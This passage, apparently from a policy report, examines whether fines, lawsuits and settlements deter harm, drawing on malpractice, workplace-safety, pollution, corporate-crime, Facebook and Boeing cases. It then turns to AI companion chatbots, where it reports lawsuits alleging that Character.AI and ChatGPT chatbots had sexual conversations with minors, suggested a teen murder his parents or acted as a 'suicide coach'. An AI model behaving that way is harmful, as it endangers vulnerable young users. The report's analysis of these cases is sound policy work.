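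Changing the required standard of care may affect the quality of care more than changing the payout. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied states that had rewritten their legal definition of negligence. They found signs that care improved when the law raised the clinical standard, and no sign that it got worse when the law lowered it. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement appeared in areas where care had been relatively poor. In an earlier version of the study, Frakes and Jena used damages caps to estimate that the existing liability system had a modest effect at most. This fits Cooter's account of sanctions, in which changing the legal standard affects behavior more than changing the penalty.

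### Why doctors may not respond

Doctors seldom feel the financial cost of their negligence. Engstrom reports that only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims brings no payment. When a claim succeeds, an insurer almost always pays it, and the doctor's premium normally stays the same. Doctors also complain that they don't know what the law requires in a given situation. Some errors are momentary lapses, which a person can't decide in advance to avoid.

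Mello and colleagues therefore favor making hospitals, rather than individual doctors, primarily responsible. Many hospitals insure themselves or pay premiums that reflect their past claims, and they can redesign a procedure that keeps going wrong. Lawsuits may also be a clearer indication of the quality of care at a hospital than of an individual doctor's care. Black, Wagner and Zabinski (2017) found that claim rates at hospitals in Florida and Texas were linked to rates of adverse events, contrary to the common complaint that malpractice suits have little to do with the quality of care.

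However, making an organization pay doesn't guarantee that it improves. In a study that Mello and colleagues reviewed, Stevenson and co-authors found that nursing homes with more costly claims in the previous 18 months did no better on nine measures of quality. The lawsuits may have prompted improvements that the study couldn't detect, because homes with worse care would have attracted more claims in the first place. But the study is one of the few direct tests of whether organizations do better after they pay.

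### Workers' compensation and deaths at work

Harm leads to payment much more reliably under workers' compensation, the insurance that US employers carry for injuries on the job. Injured workers can generally collect without proving fault. In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), the economists Moore and Viscusi used a 1982 household survey and new official data on workplace deaths to examine how death rates varied with the benefits workers could claim. They estimated that the death rate would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation.

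Insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care, so the effect could have gone the other way. Moore and Viscusi concluded that employers' incentive to avoid higher premiums was at least strong enough to offset this. They also found that premiums greatly overstate what the insurance costs employers, because workers accept lower wages in return for better benefits. But an employer whose premium depends on its own record still saves money by preventing accidents.

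The 20 percent figure is a projection. Every state had a workers' compensation program by 1982, so Moore and Viscusi had no state without one to study and had to extrapolate from differences in benefits. States with generous benefits may also have had safer industries or stricter safety rules, and a statistical model can only partly correct for such differences. The estimate is therefore less reliable than one based on a sudden change in the law. Still, workers' compensation comes much closer to charging employers for the harm they cause than malpractice law does to charging doctors for theirs.

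### Publicity about a fine

A public fine costs a company money and also reveals what the company did. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) separates these two effects using a press-release rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. In 2009 OSHA adopted a common rule for publicizing the violations its inspectors found. If the penalty was at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, it sent a press release to local newspapers and the trade press. A workplace fined $39,000 and one fined $41,000 paid almost the same amount, but in most regions only the second was likely to appear in the news.

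In a 2017 draft, Johnson estimated that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73 percent, at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Earlier researchers had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. Serious accidents near the publicized workplace also became less common. The accident result matters because OSHA inspects less than 1 percent of workplaces a year and violations come to light only where it inspects, while a death is much harder to miss.

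The published paper equates one press release with 210 additional inspections. The 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, so the conversion evidently depends heavily on how it is calculated. The estimated 73 percent reduction is a better guide, and it also appears in the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

Employers improved safety after the press releases only in areas where labor unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that workers there can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay, so employers try to avoid it. A press release could also have reminded nearby managers that OSHA was active, but that reminder should have worked just as well where unions were weak.

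The workplaces just above and just below the cutoff paid similar fines, so the fines can't explain why their neighbors behaved differently. A secret settlement involves a payment but little of the publicity that fines above the cutoff received. To change a company's behavior, news coverage would also need to reach someone with leverage over it, as unionized workers had over employers in Johnson's study. Large business customers might have that leverage over an AI company, but individual teenagers who use a companion chatbot probably don't.

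### One fine and the neighboring mills

The largest effect of fines themselves comes from a study of water pollution. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large US pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit that limited its discharges of certain pollutants, and it had to report its discharges every month. Regulators recorded 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines. The fines averaged $48,000 each, or less than $3,000 per recorded violation.

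Shimshack and Ward found that in the year after a regulator fined a mill, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds among all mills in the state. A little over 2 percent of mills were in violation in an average month, so this is a fall to less than 1 percent. Almost all of the effect came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to impose fines, which alone cut violations by 64 percent. The additional effect on the fined mill was too small to distinguish from zero. Comparing only the fined mill with its neighbors would have made fines look almost ineffective, because violations fell at the neighboring mills too.

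A 10 percent larger fine reduced violations by only about 1 percent more, but formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. The mills seem to have learned from the fines that their regulator was serious, whereas the small fine in the Haifa day-care centers may have reassured parents. Mills may also have feared bad publicity or harsher treatment next time, so the true penalty was probably larger than the fine.

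The effect appeared to fade. In the second year the estimated reduction was 27 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A regulator would therefore have to keep imposing fines to keep violations down.

The mills in this study reported their own pollution, so a mill that feared a fine could have falsified its figures instead of cleaning up. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs of this by checking whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. Employees who falsified reports also risked prison. The improvement after fines probably wasn't just the end of an unusually bad spell either, because fines came more than five months after the violation on average, and bad spells at a mill typically faded within about three months.

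A fine may also have been part of a wider crackdown, which is harder to rule out. Only eight of the 23 regulators in the study imposed any fines for these pollutants, and a regulator that starts fining mills may also be pressuring them in ways that no database records. The two-thirds figure could therefore include the effect of that other pressure. The study also can't show what fines would do without monitoring, because inspectors visited each mill about once a year throughout.

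### What else liability discourages

Legal pressure can reduce harm by reducing the activity that causes it, including the useful part of that activity. Doctors may avoid risky operations or move to states where patients sue less. Courtemanche and Garuccio found that the number of doctors rose after damages caps in several studies but not in others. In the most informative comparison, by Pesko and co-authors, caps increased the supply of doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but had no detectable effect in those with a low risk, as one would expect if liability had been keeping some doctors away.

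Having more doctors helps patients who need one, but Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that a full assessment of caps would also have to include what injured patients lose when courts limit their awards.

Polluting companies have responded in similar ways. Shimshack and Ward describe earlier research by Deily and Gray, who found that steel plants were more likely to close if they could expect heavy enforcement. Gray and Shadbegian found that companies did less of their production in states with strict regulations. Some of the fall in pollution in a strict state may therefore be pollution that moved to another state. An AI company could likewise withdraw a chatbot from a state with strict liability and keep offering it elsewhere. Counting injuries only in that state would make the law look successful, even though the chatbot was no safer.

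### The conditions behind an effect, and AI products

Legal cost had a large effect on the mills, probably a moderate one on employers and little measurable effect on doctors. No study has varied the conditions one at a time, so any explanation of the pattern is partly guesswork. But the settings differ in ways that the economic argument would lead one to look for:

| Condition | Paper mills | Workers' compensation | Malpractice suits | AI chatbots |
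|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular checks | Monthly reports and about one inspection a year | Injured workers file claims | Mostly only after a patient complains | Company logs, with limited outside access |
| Measurable harm | Yes, against a permit limit | Yes, for deaths | Often hard to tell negligence from bad luck | Easy for some harms, hard for others |
| Predictable payment | No, about one fine for every 18 violations | Mostly | No, few victims sue | No |
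| The payer can fix the cause | Yes | Largely | Often not, because an insurer pays | Yes, for a company that controls its own model |

A fine doesn't seem to have to be predictable to change behavior, since the mills usually got away with violations and still responded strongly when a regulator fined one of them. They faced a clear limit, constant measurement and a penalty that neighboring mills could see. An unpredictable fine may be enough when everyone knows exactly which conduct would bring it on.

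AI products best meet the condition that the company paying for the harm can also fix its cause. A doctor's lapse may never happen again in the same form, but a faulty chatbot can give the same harmful reply to thousands of people, and the company can correct it for all of them at once. AI companies are therefore more like mills than individual doctors. This is less true of a small company that builds an app on another developer's model, because it can change the app's instructions and filters but not the model's weights.

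Regular measurement of AI systems' behavior is possible but mostly not in place. A company that keeps its users' conversations has a more detailed record of its product's behavior than any mill had of its wastewater, but the mills had to report their figures to a regulator who could compare them with a limit. Magat and Viscusi (1990), in *Effectiveness of the EPA's Regulatory Enforcement*, noted another advantage of pollution rules: they directly limit what the regulator wants to reduce. If mills obey the limits, the water should get cleaner. A limit on chatbot replies that mention suicide would be much less reliable, because a company could meet it by blocking the word and still leave a distressed user without help.

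Payment for AI harms is unpredictable and often not visible. AI also has no settled standard of care yet that is comparable to a mill's permit, though legislators or courts could create one for particular features. Fines are therefore most likely to change AI products where an outsider can count failures against a clear rule, such as a requirement to keep children out of an adult chatbot. They are less likely to work for a harm such as emotional dependence, which develops over months and which the company, the user and a court might each measure differently.

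## How often companies that paid broke the rules again

The studies of malpractice law and pollution fines mostly measured how liability affects everyone who could face it. Researchers have also examined specific deterrence, meaning whether companies that have already settled a case break the rules again. They have mostly studied US companies that settled federal criminal cases, because Duke University and the University of Virginia keep a public registry of those settlements.

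### Counting repeat violations

A repeat violation is a breach of the same or a related duty by the same company after an earlier case has ended. To count repeat violations, a researcher has to decide how similar the duties must be, whether a corporate group counts as one company, and whether the later misconduct must have happened after the earlier settlement or only been discovered after it.

In these three cases, whether HSBC broke the rules again depends on whether one goes by the dates of its settlements or of its misconduct. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) describes how the bank admitted in 2012 to helping drug cartels launder money, and paid $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. HSBC settled a case over currency-trading fraud the year after that agreement expired, and another in 2019 over helping American clients evade taxes. Lund and Sarin conclude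 that the agreements did not appear to deter the bank. But according to the Justice Department's announcements, the currency fraud took place in 2010 and 2011 and the tax evasion between 2000 and 2010, so the 2012 agreement could not have prevented either.

Researchers have counted repeat offenders among companies with federal criminal cases in three studies. Claypool (2019), in *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, started with companies that had signed deferred or non-prosecution agreements. Lund and Sarin included guilty pleas too, but only for listed companies. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, used the same registry and years as Lund and Sarin but left out foreign companies, which removes HSBC, Barclays and UBS.

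| Count | Companies included | Test for a repeat offender | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claypool | Companies with an agreement since 1992 | A later federal criminal case | 38, or roughly 8 percent |
| *Corporate Crime and Punishment* | US and foreign listed companies, 2001–2018 | More than one criminal case | 51 of 272, or 19 percent |
| Shirley | US listed companies, 2001–2018 | More than one plea or agreement | 22 of about 184, or 12 percent |

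The 8 percent in the table is a share of companies, and it assumes that each of the other agreements went to a different company. Claypool instead reports that the 38 companies held 15 percent of all 535 agreements. Lund and Sarin's figures also depend on whether companies or cases are counted, since their 51 repeat offenders are a fifth of the companies but account for more than a third of the cases.

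Judges use a narrower definition of a repeat offender. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Double Standard in the Sentencing Guidelines*, the federal sentencing guidelines count a deferred prosecution agreement as part of an individual's criminal record but not a company's. A company that has signed three such agreements could therefore still be sentenced as a first offender.

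Similar problems will arise with AI companies. Suppose a company settles a suit over its chatbot's replies about suicide, and a year later the chatbot sends sexual messages to a child. This is a repeat violation if the duty is defined broadly as protecting children, but not if it is defined narrowly as handling talk of suicide safely. A new suit might also concern conversations from before the settlement, in which case it would not show whether the settlement worked.

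### Size and scrutiny

Thirty-six of Claypool's 38 repeat offenders had appeared on the *Forbes* list of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. Lund and Sarin also found that repeat offenders were much larger than companies with a single case.

Large companies would appear more often in these counts even if their employees were no less honest. Suppose each company division has a 1 percent chance per year of committing an offense that prosecutors charge. Over ten years, a company with one division has about a 0.4 percent chance of facing two or more cases, while a company with 50 divisions has a 96 percent chance. Prosecutors also have reason to pursue well-known companies because those cases attract more attention, as Lund and Sarin acknowledge. A rate per employee would be more informative, but none of the three counts provides one.

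Lund and Sarin suspect that fines are also too small to deter large companies. Repeat offenders paid $256 million on average, about twice as much as one-time offenders. But this came to only 0.22 percent of their assets, compared with 16.84 percent for one-time offenders. The size of this gap may be misleading, since a few tiny companies fined as much as their assets were worth could have raised the average for one-time offenders. Repeat offenders also paid less, relative to their size, for later offenses than for their first, which is harder to explain if prosecutors were trying to deter them. But the later offenses may have been less serious.

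A settlement can also lead people to discover more violations. Boeing's 2025 agreement with prosecutors, for example, requires the aircraft maker to promptly report any evidence that its employees defrauded a regulator or an airline. Lund and Sarin checked whether extra scrutiny explained their results and found that repeat offenders were no more likely than others to have had a compliance monitor or required audits. This doesn't rule out scrutiny as an explanation, because journalists, whistleblowers and prosecutors may all watch a company more closely after a scandal. Shirley found more later prosecutions of companies that had signed agreements with federal prosecutors in Manhattan, who have a reputation for aggressive enforcement. Closer scrutiny could explain this, but the finding rests on only 12 agreements.

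Slow enforcement can make repeat offending look rarer than it is. Shirley estimates that authorities typically punish misconduct two to four years after it ends, so a recent settlement can look successful only because they have not yet charged the company with later misconduct.

### Agreements compared with convictions

Claypool concludes that deferred and non-prosecution agreements do not prevent companies from breaking the law again. The count shows that some companies faced new cases, but without a comparison group, it can't show whether those companies would have behaved better after a conviction.

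In a working paper, Shirley studied 127 agreements and 85 guilty pleas by US listed companies, comparing each company's years before and after its first settlement. Shirley dated each crime by when the company committed it rather than when the case ended, which avoids the problem with HSBC.

The estimated probability that a company would commit a crime in a given year and later be charged for it fell by 14 percentage points after an agreement, but did not detectably change after a guilty plea. This difference is statistically significant for all crimes together but not for financial crimes such as bribery and fraud, for which the estimated probability fell by 18 points after an agreement and 21 points after a plea. The estimate for pleas is very imprecise because only 18 of the pleas in the sample concerned financial crimes.

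Shirley also looked at violations of federal, state and local regulations, which became about 7 percentage points more likely after an agreement. The difference between agreements and guilty pleas was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents the increase as a disadvantage of agreements. For financial crimes, the estimated increase was larger after a plea.

These results are weaker evidence for agreements than they may seem. Every company in the sample had committed a crime before its first settlement, so its record would probably have improved somewhat even if the settlement did nothing. Prosecutors also choose which companies get an agreement. They used agreements in 38 of 43 foreign-bribery cases but guilty pleas in 30 of 34 environmental cases, and the companies with agreements were much larger. Shirley's method accounts for lasting differences between companies,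 but not for differences in how their records would have changed anyway. Shirley therefore describes the results as associations rather than effects.

Shirley thinks the reforms that agreements require are a plausible reason for the fall in later crimes. However, agreements that required a compliance program, a compliance overseer or an independent monitor did not have a significantly greater effect than those that didn't. The sample included only 36 monitors, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

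De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019), in *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, compared the business results of 109 companies that signed agreements with those of 496 that the government prosecuted. After three years, stock returns were 21 percentage points lower for the companies with agreements, and sales and employment had each grown about 11 points less. This counts against the claim that agreements protect shareholders and workers, though the two groups of companies may have differed from the start. The study didn't measure misconduct, and the weaker results don't show that agreements failed to reform companies, since a company that stops paying bribes may well lose sales.

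In *The Ethics of Deferred Prosecution Agreements for MNEs Culpable of Foreign Corruption*, De Vita and Vozza (2024) use philosophy and law to ask whether it is right to let multinational companies settle foreign bribery cases through these agreements. Comparisons of repeat violations can't answer this moral question, which would remain even if the agreements turned out to reduce them.

### The case for agreements and the case against

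Defenders of agreements argue first that prosecutors get cooperation in return for leniency. Evidence of corporate crime is mostly inside the company, which has little reason to hand it over if it faces conviction either way. *Non-Prosecution of Corporations* (Alexander and Lee, 2018) uses an economic model of law enforcement to analyze this exchange. If cooperation helps prosecutors catch more offenders, agreements could improve general deterrence even when they do little to change the company that signs.

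Defenders also say that agreements can reform a company without ruining it. Their standard example of ruin is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after prosecutors charged it over its work for the energy company Enron. According to De Franco and colleagues, 28,000 employees eventually lost their jobs. A convicted company can also lose its government contracts or licenses. Prosecutors who accept a guilty plea seldom dictate specific reforms, according to Shirley, but agreements often include them.

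The fear that a conviction will ruin a company may be exaggerated. Shirley cites research by Markoff, who found that no company convicted between 2001 and 2010 went out of business because of the conviction. But prosecutors may have offered agreements to the companies that a conviction would have destroyed, so this doesn't prove that they could safely have convicted everyone. *Does Conviction Matter?* (Alexander and Arlen, 2018) examines the criticism that agreements weaken deterrence by sparing a company's reputation. Customers and suppliers may avoid a company because of what they learn about its conduct, however the case ends. Shirley reports Alexander and Arlen's conclusion that the form of settlement should make no difference to the damage to its reputation.

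The most serious criticism is that prosecutors rarely carry out the threat an agreement depends on. Claypool found that the Justice Department had penalized companies for breaking their promise to obey the law in only seven of 535 cases, extending the agreement in four and prosecuting in three. In 21 cases, a company faced a new criminal case during its agreement or within 18 months of its end, and the department took no action over the apparent breach. Some of that misconduct may have predated the agreement, as HSBC's did. Even so, a company's lawyers could reasonably have told its managers that a breach was unlikely to lead to a serious penalty.

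Prosecutors have since relied less on deferred and non-prosecution agreements. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies, counted 22 of these agreements and 75 corporate guilty pleas in 2024 in its *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update*.

### Facebook's privacy orders

Facebook's privacy cases were civil, so they don't appear in the counts of criminal cases. They are a useful comparison because the company paid nothing in the first case and a record sum in the second.

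In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of promising users privacy and then exposing their information. In December 2009, for example, the company had changed the site in a way that made public the friend lists users had marked as private. Facebook settled without a fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first offense of this kind. The settlement order became final in August 2012 and was to last 20 years. It barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy or overriding their settings without their consent. Facebook also had to run a privacy program and have an outside assessor review it every two years.

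PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm that assessed Facebook's privacy controls, reported that they were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. In December 2015, during that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Most of them had never installed the app, which had collected their data through friends who had.

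In July 2019 the government accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order in several ways. Four months after the order became final, the company had removed a notice from its main privacy page warning that friends' apps could receive a user's information. It had also targeted ads using phone numbers that people provided for account security. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty the FTC had ever obtained. The penalty was about 9 percent of the company's 2018 revenue and 23 percent of its profit. Facebook had told investors three months earlier to expect a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it left Facebook's financial incentives in place.

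The payment came too late to explain the main change to the feature behind the Cambridge Analytica affair. Facebook had stopped giving new apps access to friends' data in 2014 and had cut off most existing apps in 2015, although the government alleged that some kept their access until 2018. The 2019 settlement did require some changes to the product. It barred Facebook from using phone numbers that users had given for security to target advertising, and it required a privacy review of every new product before launch. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify personally that the company was complying, and a false certification could bring criminal penalties.

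In November 2021 Facebook, by then renamed Meta, shut down its face-recognition system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. Meta cited public concern about the technology, but it was also under the 2019 order, which restricted face recognition, and had paid $650 million to settle a suit under Illinois's biometric privacy law. The settlement and the 2019 penalty probably contributed to the decision, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

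In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had violated the newer order too. A new outside assessor had found gaps in the privacy program, so the stricter assessment rules had at least exposed problems. The FTC also alleged that Messenger Kids, a chat app for children, had let them talk to people their parents hadn't approved. The alleged conduct took place from 2017 to 2019, after the first order but before a court approved the second in 2020. It would count as a repeat violation after 2012 but not as evidence that the $5 billion penalty had failed. Meta denied the allegations and challenged the FTC's authority in court. Its 2026 child-safety settlement with a group of states would count as a repeat only if child safety and privacy are treated as related duties.

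The record is therefore fairly good evidence that the 2012 order, which required no payment and had a lenient assessor, didn't keep Facebook within the rules. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the $5 billion payment, because the same settlement also changed the assessor's duties and made the chief executive answerable.

### Boeing's 737 MAX agreements

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the nose down, and the pilots were unfamiliar with changes Boeing had made to it. According to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026), prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about those changes. The allegation concerned the FAA group that decided how much extra training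 pilots would need.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and deferred the prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and $243.6 million to the government as a criminal penalty. Boeing also had to run a compliance program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor.

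On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the US Justice Department was due to end, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts, and investigators found no record of the removal. In May 2024 the department said Boeing had breached the agreement.

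The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing sets out why the department concluded that the company hadn't done enough to prevent false statements to the FAA about whether its aircraft were fit to fly. Boeing's own assessments had identified a risk in assembling aircraft out of sequence, but senior executives prioritized moving planes through the factory. The company received numerous reports that workers had removed parts without creating the required record, and hundreds of reports about improper "stamping," the process by which employees sign off their work as complete. In April 2024 it told prosecutors about false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

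The Justice Department found that Boeing had failed to build the anti-fraud program it had promised, particularly in manufacturing. It did not find that Boeing had again deceived the FAA about pilot training. Because Boeing breached a related duty and the agreement itself, this counts as a repeat violation under the broader definition but not under a strict one.

Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) proposal would have required Boeing to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety, and an independent monitor to file public summaries of its annual reports. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea that December. He was concerned that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor, according to the public broadcaster OPB (2025). He also objected that Boeing could have vetoed the choice, according to The Texas Lawbook.

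The Trump administration's Justice Department then dropped the demand for a guilty plea. The non-prosecution agreement of May 2025 raised the criminal penalty to $487.2 million, the legal maximum, but credited Boeing for the half it had paid in 2021, so it owed another $243.6 million. Boeing also agreed to pay the families $444.5 million more and again promised to invest $455 million, which could include money it had spent since July 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would retain a compliance consultant of its own choosing instead of a monitor.

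Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, although he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability." Judges have much less power over such agreements than over guilty pleas. A law scholar argued on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), a Columbia Law School site, that O'Connor almost certainly could not have rejected the 2024 plea deal if the parties had written it as a deferred prosecution agreement.

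Some of the victims' families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against them, holding that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left in it to challenge. The court also found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. It denied a rehearing in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's public case record, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

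The FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX, rather than the payments, made Boeing fix the fault behind the crashes. The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020, two months before Boeing signed its first agreement. To end the grounding, Boeing had to redesign MCAS so that it compared two sensors instead of relying on one and could no longer repeatedly push the nose down. Pilots also had to train in a flight simulator. Boeing could not avoid these conditions, because no US airline could carry passengers on the aircraft until the FAA approved it.

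The 2021 agreement probably changed some of Boeing's internal procedures. The department credits the company with new rules and training on how employees communicate with regulators, which it describes as a direct response to the original deception. It also credits Boeing with strengthening its compliance office, but Boeing had created that office and appointed its first global chief compliance officer in May 2020, during the criminal investigation but before the agreement. After three years, the department found that the compliance program still had significant gaps in the factories, where a mistake could make an aircraft unsafe.

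After the panel blew off, the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production and stepped up its inspections. This gave Boeing a direct financial reason to improve its factories, because it could not raise production until the FAA was satisfied. The FAA allowed a modest increase in October 2025. The Justice Department's reasons for accepting the 2025 agreement included Boeing's improvements under this closer oversight and the FAA's commitment to continue it. Any improvement in Boeing's manufacturing since 2024 may therefore owe more to the FAA's control over production than to the second penalty.

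## What AI companies changed when they were sued or fined

Boeing and Facebook each made an important fix before paying their largest penalties, and AI companies have mostly done the same. Six cases are public enough to compare: two involving chatbots, and one each involving Facebook's face recognition, Tesla's driver assistance, a developer that downloaded pirated books, and a search engine for faces.

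### Character.AI before the settlements

Character.AI let users talk to more than 10 million chatbot characters created by other users. Nolan reports that Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had sexualized conversations with one based on *Game of Thrones* before he died. Garcia sued in October 2024, and that week the company announced a pop-up message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide-prevention line, and a reminder after an hour of chatting. A second suit, that December, alleged that a chatbot had suggested to a 17-year-old that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The same week, Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18, meant to steer away from romantic and suggestive replies.

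The separate model could have been a real engineering fix, because it changed what the chatbot wrote and not just who could use it, but the outside evidence is discouraging. In 2025 the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative had adults talk to the chatbots for 50 hours on accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. Both groups were campaigning for tougher protections, and they had no comparable figures from before the new model, so they couldn't tell whether it had improved anything.

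Another restriction worked, but only on teenagers who gave their real age. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* found that accounts listed as belonging to 14-, 16- and 17-year-olds couldn't open characters based on popular fiction or on real people. An adult account could, and any child can create one by lying about their age.

In October 2025, less than a year after trying to build a safer chatbot for teenagers, Character.AI went much further and decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s. The ban would start by 25 November. Until then, the company would limit teenagers to two hours of chat a day, then gradually to less. Software would estimate each user's age from their conversations and other data, and adults it misjudged could prove their age with identification. The company would also drop its teen version, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025).

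Character.AI told Fortune (2025) that it was responding at least partly to questions from regulators, while Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks before the announcement, and two US senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before. The lawsuits had been running for a year and had led only to milder changes, so the new political pressure probably decided the timing. But the lawsuits had helped create that pressure. Garcia had testified to the Senate in September.

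The ban also cost the company fairly little. Of 21.6 million US accounts created by March 2025, about 2.1 million had a declared age under 18, so the company gave up open-ended chats on roughly a tenth of these accounts. If many more users were children who had lied about their age, enforcing the ban properly would have cost more, which gave the company a reason not to check ages too closely.

It is unknown how many minors still get through. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, describes signing up with a false age as easy but has only anecdotes about minors who do it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a larger outside test, covers 1,586 exchanges between simulated users and two of the site's companion characters, but it examines the characters' replies, not the age rules.

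### The settlements, the bankruptcy and the auction

The January 2026 settlements covered families in several states, including Colorado, Texas and New York. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI announced more safety measures in 2026, including closer monitoring of conversations and better help for users who express suicidal thoughts. Because the settlement terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the families bargained for these measures or the company had planned them anyway.

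In the same week as the settlements, Kentucky's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its app still lacked meaningful age verification and effective chat filters, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. This was the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that by May some other companies had begun to change their policies and practices in case states investigated them too. That would be general deterrence, although new policies don't necessarily make a product safer.

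Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). But in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) found that the company's own filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the bankruptcy court that the company's safeguards might not survive a sale. Several of these states had been investigating since Garcia's suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They had also tried to negotiate terms with the company but hadn't reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) sets out their objections. The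 ban on open-ended chats covered only users the company had correctly identified as minors, teenagers could get around it, and it didn't cover a feature called Stories. Their main objection was that the ban was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time," including by a buyer.

The states wanted any buyer to accept nine conditions, including age checks that don't depend only on a self-declared birthday, limits on minors' open-ended chats, and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. The draft contract for buyers that the company filed in November contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The court ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to review any sale, but the ombudsman advises on what a sale would mean for users' privacy (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*), not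 on how safely the chatbots talk to teenagers.

The first bidder for the Character.AI app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that had existed for one day. The judge made Character.AI reveal that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bidder, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The opening bid was $10 million, and its terms put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

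Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's December auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

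These assurances may protect fewer children than they seem to. The company can hold back only the accounts it knows belong to minors, and the states believe it classed many children as adults between 2022 and 2025. The ban is also only a commitment in a press release, though the judge could make it binding by writing the states' conditions into the order approving the sale. Otherwise the new owner could let teenagers back into open-ended chats whenever the revenue seemed worth the risk. It would then face the same kind of lawsuits, but a company formed in November to make one purchase may have few other assets to lose, which is the judgment-proof problem again.

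### OpenAI after the Raine suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach." OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. The company announced plans for parental controls on the day of the suit and released them about a month later.

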